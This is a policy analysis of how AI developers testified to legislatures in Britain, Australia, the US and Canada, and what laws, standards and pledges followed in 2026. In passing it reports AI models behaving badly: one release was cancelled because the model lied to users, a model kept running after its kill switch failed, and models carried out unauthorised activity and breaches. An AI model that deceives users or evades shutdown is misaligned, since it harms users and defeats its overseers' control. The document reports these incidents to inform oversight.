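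So the strong version of Amodei's warning, that AI could turn almost anyone into a capable attacker, looks doubtful for 2025 and untested for 2026. The weaker version, that AI could seriously help people who already have skills and money, matches what Anthropic now believes about Mythos 5. In a closed session, a committee could ask Amodei which steps were missing in 2023, which models can now supply them, and whether he would fund outsiders to repeat the trial with his newest model.

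### Anthropic's pledge to pause, and what replaced it

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

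Amodei can't have given the pledge in his Senate testimony, because Anthropic published the policy eight weeks after he testified. He defended it that November in a speech at the British government's AI Safety Summit, a diplomatic meeting where no committee could question him. Anthropic had also reserved the right to amend the policy. On this evidence, the company abandoned a public promise, but not one Amodei had made to the Senate. Other Anthropic employees have testified since, so committee staff should search their written statements for the pledge before accusing anyone of misleading a legislature.

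Anthropic came close to doing what the old pledge required when it put off its next model in November 2026. Amodei said the delay was "primarily" to improve the model's security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He also says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably lacked the significant lead that its revised policy makes a condition for a delay. It therefore appears to have done more than that policy required.

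The delay is still a weaker safeguard than the pledge was. Under the pledge, training would stop until the safeguards were good enough. The delay runs until January, and Anthropic alone will decide whether to extend it.

The Business Times reports that Amodei also wants the government to be able to halt a model's development. Such a law would restore much of the old pledge and also bind Anthropic's rivals, which addresses the company's reason for dropping it. A critic could object that calling for a law doesn't commit Anthropic to anything until Congress passes it. Members can test this by asking whether Anthropic would reinstate the pledge if OpenAI and Google signed the same one.

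OpenAI's record is also mixed. In July 2023 it promised to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and former staff told reporters that the team had never received close to that share. After senators asked about the promise, Altman described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

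A promise of a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power is much smaller than a promise of a fifth of its current computing power. By OpenAI's own figures, that power grew about 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 level would be about 2% of the 2025 total. In October 2026, Jason Kwon told Australian legislators that alignment received a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's compute, which is well above the first amount and probably below the second. Committees should record the exact wording of a promise on the day a company makes it.

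OpenAI kept a more recent promise at least once. In a September post, Lehane pledged that OpenAI would slow or stop any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. Less than three weeks later, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which testers had found was good at lying to users, according to Fladgate. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

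A developer that is willing to stop may not be able to. Fladgate also describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

The November essay also includes a promise that OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity scores over time, even though rivals could use them, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Staff, like anyone else, will be able to see whether the scores appear, but checking them will be harder. Diario TI reports that they come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't examine.

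### How a rule can protect the companies that ask for it

Many of the positions above would bind the companies that hold them, and critics suspect that the companies hold them for that reason. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests rather than the public's. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and design it mainly for their own benefit. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained that a company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more.

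If a licence cost $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a figure chosen only for illustration, Anthropic could cover it with about five hours of revenue, based on the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of 2026. A start-up with revenue of $40 million a year would have to spend half its revenue.

Large companies can gain from such a rule without asking for it. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology vendors they used by about 15% in the short run. The market for those vendors became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share.

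Supporters of frontier rules usually defend them by saying they would exempt small companies. In 2023, according to GeekWire, Altman said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the most powerful models, including OpenAI. Lehane also wants the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He argues this would reduce private power because those laboratories now largely write their own rules.

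An exemption protects a university group or a company building a customer service tool. It helps much less with the competitors that the leading developers have most reason to fear, such as Thinking Machines Lab, which would lose the exemption just as it caught up. Legislators can reduce that problem by having the government pay for the tests, or by giving new entrants the same tests at a fixed price with a deadline for results.

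### The antitrust exemption

Amodei asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. The waiver would protect these companies by letting them make agreements with one another that would otherwise be risky or illegal, whereas a licence can protect them by keeping newcomers out.

He has a legal problem to solve. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agreed to delay better products would risk a lawsuit in which good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

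Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission warned of "moat digging" because he objected to combining new rules with an exemption. The rules could keep other companies out, while the exemption could let those already in the market stop competing.

*Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez accepts the risks are real and wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. A committee chair would therefore be wrong to call him as a witness against regulation. He might support a compulsory test run by a government and still oppose a private agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI.

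Some cooperation doesn't seem to need a waiver. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. Sharing access for safety tests restricts competition far less than agreeing on when to train. Amodei's request for a waiver is strongest for agreements about pace, and a committee should ask him which agreements his lawyers have told him he can't make.

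If the list is convincing, Congress could model a supervised antitrust exemption on Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose, and officials take part in the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI version could also expire after two years and allow smaller developers to attend. Congress would learn more about Amodei's motives from his response to those conditions than from asking about his motives again.

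### What lobbying records can add

American companies must file quarterly reports on their federal lobbying. OpenAI's spending rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Cohere, a critic of the leading developers, increased its spending from $70,000 to $230,000. The reports list bills and agencies, but a company doesn't have to disclose which side it took or what it asked for. Staff should use the reports to find out which offices a company contacted, then ask those offices for the emails and proposed amendments.

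Political donations are easier to interpret. Lehane lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group soon targeted Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the act. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation doesn't prove that OpenAI's support was insincere, but it gives a committee good reason to ask him whether he shares the company's position. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, which is consistent with what the company tells legislators.

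### When a self-serving claim is true

A company's claim can be correct even when the company profits from it. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), began supporting international limits on them in 1986. Critics noticed that it expected to sell the substitutes, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the limits worked.

The companies that oppose rules also have interests. Jensen Huang, who rejected new AI regulations in September 2026, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace, and if legislators believed him, Meta could keep setting its own pace. A committee that discounted every witness with money at stake would have almost no one from the industry to hear from.

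Legislators can learn more by looking at what each proposal would cost the company that supports it. Anthropic and OpenAI both back three bills to tighten export controls, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Those bills would slow their Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales, but would cost the two developers very little. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the bills are needed, and legislators should rely on officials and independent experts instead.

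Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is different because it would hold back Anthropic's own research. Even so, the leading company would lose less by waiting if every company behind it had to wait too.

A committee would learn most from a developer's support for rules that hurt the leading developers in particular. It could ask Altman and Amodei whether they would accept legal liability for damage done by a model that escapes during testing, publication of every serious incident, and an official's power to refuse a release. OpenAI rejected the last of these in its June blueprint, while Amodei's November proposals would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or use, which could stop Anthropic's own next product.

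## What legislatures did with the testimony

By early December 2026, committees in Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States had all questioned witnesses about advanced AI, but none of the four countries had passed a national law letting an official refuse the release of a frontier model. Some of the hearings did lead British MPs to draw up plans for a regulator and Australian ministers to promise compulsory standards.

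Press coverage often makes such steps sound more final than they are. A recommendation is advice from a committee or an expert group, and ministers can ignore it. A government decision is something ministers have announced or done, though they may still need a vote to carry it out. A bill is a proposed law, while a law has passed the legislature and binds companies.

### Britain: ten gaps and a proposed bill

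The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026, 36 days after questioning four developers and AISI. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards and recommended ways to close them. The hearing contributed more to some of these findings than to others.

AISI has no legal right to examine a model before its release. At the 2026 hearing, the committee heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access to models, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. MPs had by then known about the problem for two and a half years. In May 2024 the Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. It asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused, since a refusal would have broken an agreement made at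 the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

The committee also found that no British authority has the power to restrict or halt a dangerous model. The companies said they would not release unsafe models, but SCL reports that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. AISI's director confirmed that his institute could not overrule them. The two answers were most useful together, because the value of the companies' promise depends on who decides which models are unsafe.

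The testimony probably mattered more on whistleblowing. Former employees described how contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited the companies on 22 September, the example questions it published already covered compulsory testing and incident reporting, but not whistleblowing. Its members may have planned to raise the subject anyway, because OpenAI's old exit terms had been public since 2024.

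The committee's more general claim, that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, rests entirely on testimony. The footnote cites answers to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23. Because these questions came early, the answers were probably given by the opening panel of former staff and outside researchers, several of whom are known critics of the companies. A minister who wanted to reject the report could fairly ask for a measurement that supports the claim.

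To close the gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from AISI, which would keep supplying technical evidence. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

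The power over training is the most important of these. OpenAI never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator that could only block releases would have had no role. But the committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. A British regulator could suspend a service in Britain or inspect Google DeepMind's work in London, but it couldn't stop a training run in another country.

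On 14 September, before the business committee had questioned any of the companies, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had already recommended a new law and a single regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* argues that existing law mostly applies when somebody deploys a system, which makes users responsible rather than designers. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one body covering every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in both hospitals and law firms, for example. The business committee's proposal is less open to that objection because its regulator would concentrate on high-risk systems.

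### The prime minister's response

Ministers had promised little before these reports. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models when it won power in 2024. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker complained that the government had stalled and that the expected legislation had not appeared.

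Andy Burnham, the prime minister, went further on 30 November, twelve days after *Guardrails for growth* came out. He told the Liaison Committee that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm, according to LBC. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Creating the committee is a government decision, but it places no duty on any company.

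His other proposals were international. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in that city on 27–28 November 2027. It would rest on four principles:

- People stay in control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
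- Independent experts can assess how well developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public.

Incident reports and independent assessment are also among the business committee's demands. But neither IBTimes UK's nor LBC's account of the session mentions a British bill, a regulator or a power to stop a release. Burnham said that waiting for the 2027 summit before responding would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. The business committee had likewise urged ministers not to let international talks delay protection at home. MPs could therefore reasonably ask Burnham for the date of a bill.

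He seems to have been alarmed mostly by things other than the companies' testimony. He cited the letter in which AISI warned that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control it, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would work on much more powerful systems. In the days before the session, somebody had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools. Burnham said British authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

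MPs can also introduce bills without the government. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest of several private members' bills that would curb AI. Such bills rarely become law unless ministers support them.

### Australia: from a letter to promised standards

Australia's joint select committee moved faster, sending early recommendations to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October, six days after questioning OpenAI in Sydney. On 10 November his government announced that it would introduce compulsory safety and security requirements called the Australian AI Standards. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to report incidents promptly and let independent evaluators examine their models. A new AI safety regulator would enforce the rules, which still need legislation.

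The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, contains 46 recommendations. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, they include embedding evaluators at developers, with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. A developer that trains its models abroad could meet the requirement through a network of national AI safety institutes. That option matters a great deal because the leading developers do most of their training outside Australia. However, Australia might then have to rely on AISI, which itself has no legal right of access to the models.

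The committee also tried to make companies more willing to report. Under its proposal, when a company had to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity by a model, regulators could not use that information to penalise it. They could still penalise the company using evidence from their own investigation. At the Sydney hearing, OpenAI's witness had agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if the company had not reported it. Without some protection, a company that searched its records thoroughly could expect more fines than one that didn't look. But the protection might also help a careless company escape punishment if investigators couldn't find the same facts themselves.

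Much of the final report concerns other subjects, such as licences for large data centres and payment for authors whose work companies use to train models. Senator Pocock dissented on copyright. He wants companies to ask permission first, and would leave copyright law unchanged for three years while the authorities enforce existing protections. This disagreement could slow the whole package if ministers put everything in one bill.

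The government said its standards were aligned with the committee's early advice, but it had at least two other reasons to act. Albanese had told the public about the Medicare breach on 23 September, 13 days before the hearing, and any government would have come under pressure to respond after a foreign company's model entered its health data. Ministers had also reviewed the question separately. In September 2024 they consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, and in December 2025 they shelved the idea in favour of existing laws.

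The breach best explains why ministers returned to compulsory rules when they did. The hearing may have influenced the content of the rules more than their timing, because it established why OpenAI had taken so long to tell the government. Officials' drafts from before 12 October would help settle this. If they already included a regulator and compulsory incident reports, the committee mainly gave cross-party support to a plan officials already had.

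### The United States: no comprehensive statute

Three and a half years after Altman first testified to the Senate, Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on AI. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman, proposed a licensing system much like the one he had suggested, but Congress never enacted it. The Senate's closed forums with executives led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024, which only made recommendations. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but does not regulate frontier models.

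The White House accord of September 2026 is not a law either. According to the Associated Press, it did not rule out later regulation but dealt mainly with voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The companies signed on 29 September, the day before a Senate subcommittee examined the Hugging Face break-in, so that session can't have prompted them. A likelier trigger is OpenAI's decision to cancel a model's release, which Fladgate reports led Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, to call developers' leaders to the White House.

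The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence whose head would sit in the Cabinet, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders had arranged a private briefing by Geoffrey Hinton and others a week earlier. He chose speakers who largely shared his fears, so the briefing was probably meant to persuade other senators rather than to help him decide what to propose. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027.

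By then Democrats will control both chambers, but passing a law will be harder for them than issuing subpoenas. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats will have 56. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats will have 259 seats in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to join them.

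Lawmakers don't yet agree on a bill. The leading ideas, according to the Associated Press, include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports. Lawmakers haven't decided whether a federal law should override state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the framework the White House published in March, whose requests to Congress included protecting children and keeping electricity bills from surging. That might secure Trump's signature, but those subjects have little to do with superintelligence.

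Public opinion gives members of both parties some reason to act. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But people can hold that view without agreeing on a remedy or caring enough to change their vote.

### State laws

States have done more. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The state still has to build the institutions these laws describe, and in September Newsom ordered agencies to speed up that work.

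He also published recommendations that go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and in an emergency it could order a company to shut down a model. If legislators adopted all this, California would have powers over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Britain's proposed regulator would lack, because all three companies have their headquarters in the state.

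Those recommendations came from experts whom Newsom had convened by executive order, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. For the 2025 law, the legislature drew on a report by academics whom Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. California's legislators also hold hearings on bills, but these are mostly about the wording. A company lobbyist who asks for a change to one section gets less attention than Altman did in 2023, but has a much more direct way to influence the law.

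### Canada's proposed committee

In Canada, the proposed committee had not even been formally recommended. *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) reported on 1 December that several parties were interested in a plan for a standing committee on AI. A standing committee is permanent, so its members and staff could build up knowledge instead of starting again with each inquiry. At a hearing in March, Gabriel Ste-Marie had asked Yoshua Bengio about the need for a dedicated committee. The idea was therefore around by then, but the exchange doesn't show that it came from Bengio's evidence.

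The case for a permanent committee is that several existing committees are studying AI at once, each from the point of view of its own industry or group of people, and they may call the same witnesses and hear the same opening statements. The Australian committee also recommended a standing committee for its own parliament. But a new committee in Ottawa would have no more power to make law than the existing ones.

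Canada held long hearings on an AI bill that never became law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, and the Commons industry committee began taking evidence on it in September 2023. Bengio was among the witnesses. The bill died in January 2025, regardless of the testimony, because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued when he announced his resignation.

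### How far hearings caused these outcomes

The table sets six outcomes from autumn 2026 beside the nearest hearing or briefing and the other likely causes.

| Outcome | Status | Nearest hearing or briefing | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban, 23 September | Bill | Private Senate briefing, a week before | The Hugging Face break-in |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary agreement | Senate hearing, the day after | OpenAI's cancelled release |
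| Australian AI Standards, 10 November | Government decision | Sydney hearing, 35 days before | The Medicare breach and ministers' earlier consultation |
| *Guardrails for growth*, 18 November | Recommendation | London session, 36 days before | The summer's incidents and the human rights committee's report |
| California's shutdown and self-improvement proposals, 18 November | Recommendation | No direct link | Newsom's executive order |
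| Burnham's cabinet committee, 30 November | Government decision | He announced it at the hearing | AISI's letter and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions |

Timing can't easily confirm that a hearing caused an outcome, though it can rule that out. The Sydney hearing came five weeks before the Australian standards, so it could have influenced them. But the Medicare breach led to both the questions at that hearing and the pressure for new rules, so outcomes would follow hearings closely even if hearings had no effect.

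Citations are better evidence because they show that somebody used the testimony. The British report cites witnesses' answers by question number. But MPs can look for quotations to support a view they already hold, and before the companies answered, Byrne had made clear that he distrusted voluntary self-regulation. Testimony seems most influential where it changed a committee's list of problems, as it may have done with whistleblowers. Its influence would be easier to judge if a committee published its provisional conclusions before hearing witnesses, then explained what it changed.

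The contrast between Australia and the United States suggests that the government's willingness to act matters more than the quality of a hearing. Both countries had serious incidents, and both held hearings on them within a week of each other. Albanese's government could promise legislation and expect to pass most of it. In the United States, the president opposed new limits and his party controlled Congress. Two cases can't prove the point, but it fits the 2023 hearings, which didn't produce a federal law.

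The best figures on committees' influence come from Britain. In *Selective Influence* (2011), the political scientists Meg Russell and Meghan Benton tracked recommendations made by seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40% of them and implemented a similar share. About a third of those that called for a significant change in policy succeeded. Creating a regulator able to halt AI training would be a larger change than most of these, so its chances are probably lower than one in three.

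Those figures could overstate committees' influence, since ministers sometimes accept advice to do what they had already planned. They could also understate it, since Russell and Benton found that expecting questions from a committee made officials take more care over decisions. AI developers may behave the same way. A company that expects to have to explain a delay in public has a reason to report an incident sooner, even if the law never changes.

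### Whether hearings are a substitute for action

Critics argue that hearings help politicians put off harder decisions. Members can appear on television without casting a vote that might anger a donor or the president. A company executive can support regulation in general terms and leave with a better reputation. Ministers can tell the public they are waiting for a committee's report, and then take months to answer it.

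The British record supports this. Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* announced the committee's last report of the 2019–24 Parliament, addressed to the next government. The report endorsed leaving AI to each sector's regulator. Nobody had to reject the committee's 2024 request to name uncooperative developers, because an election moved attention elsewhere. The new parliament began new inquiries, and in 2026 another committee listed access to models as a gap.

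The reply is that cancelling the hearings would not have produced laws any sooner. Congress failed to act because its members disagreed over state laws, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and, since 2025, because the president has resisted limits. Hearings can also supply details that legislators need once they have the votes. When the Senate investigated Wall Street from 1932 to 1934, its lawyer Ferdinand Pecora exposed specific abuses by leading bankers, and Congress passed major securities laws in 1933 and 1934. Voters had just elected a president and Congress willing to pass them. Democrats will control the committees from January 2027, but not the presidency.

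Sometimes the delay is much longer. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Their testimony became notorious and helped turn opinion against the industry, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority to regulate tobacco until 2009. Supporters of hearings can cite this as proof that testimony stays useful for years. But if companies automate AI research by the end of 2028, as Daniel Kokotajlo thinks they may, a law that took fifteen years to pass would come too late to govern that change.

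The critics are right about some hearings, but a committee can address the problem by tying its questions to a decision with a set date. New York's city council published its bills before it questioned the companies. In Britain, the government normally answers a select committee's report within two months, so its response to *Guardrails for growth* should come by about 18 January 2027. If ministers reply that they need more evidence before they can introduce a bill, MPs should ask exactly what evidence is missing and who could supply it.
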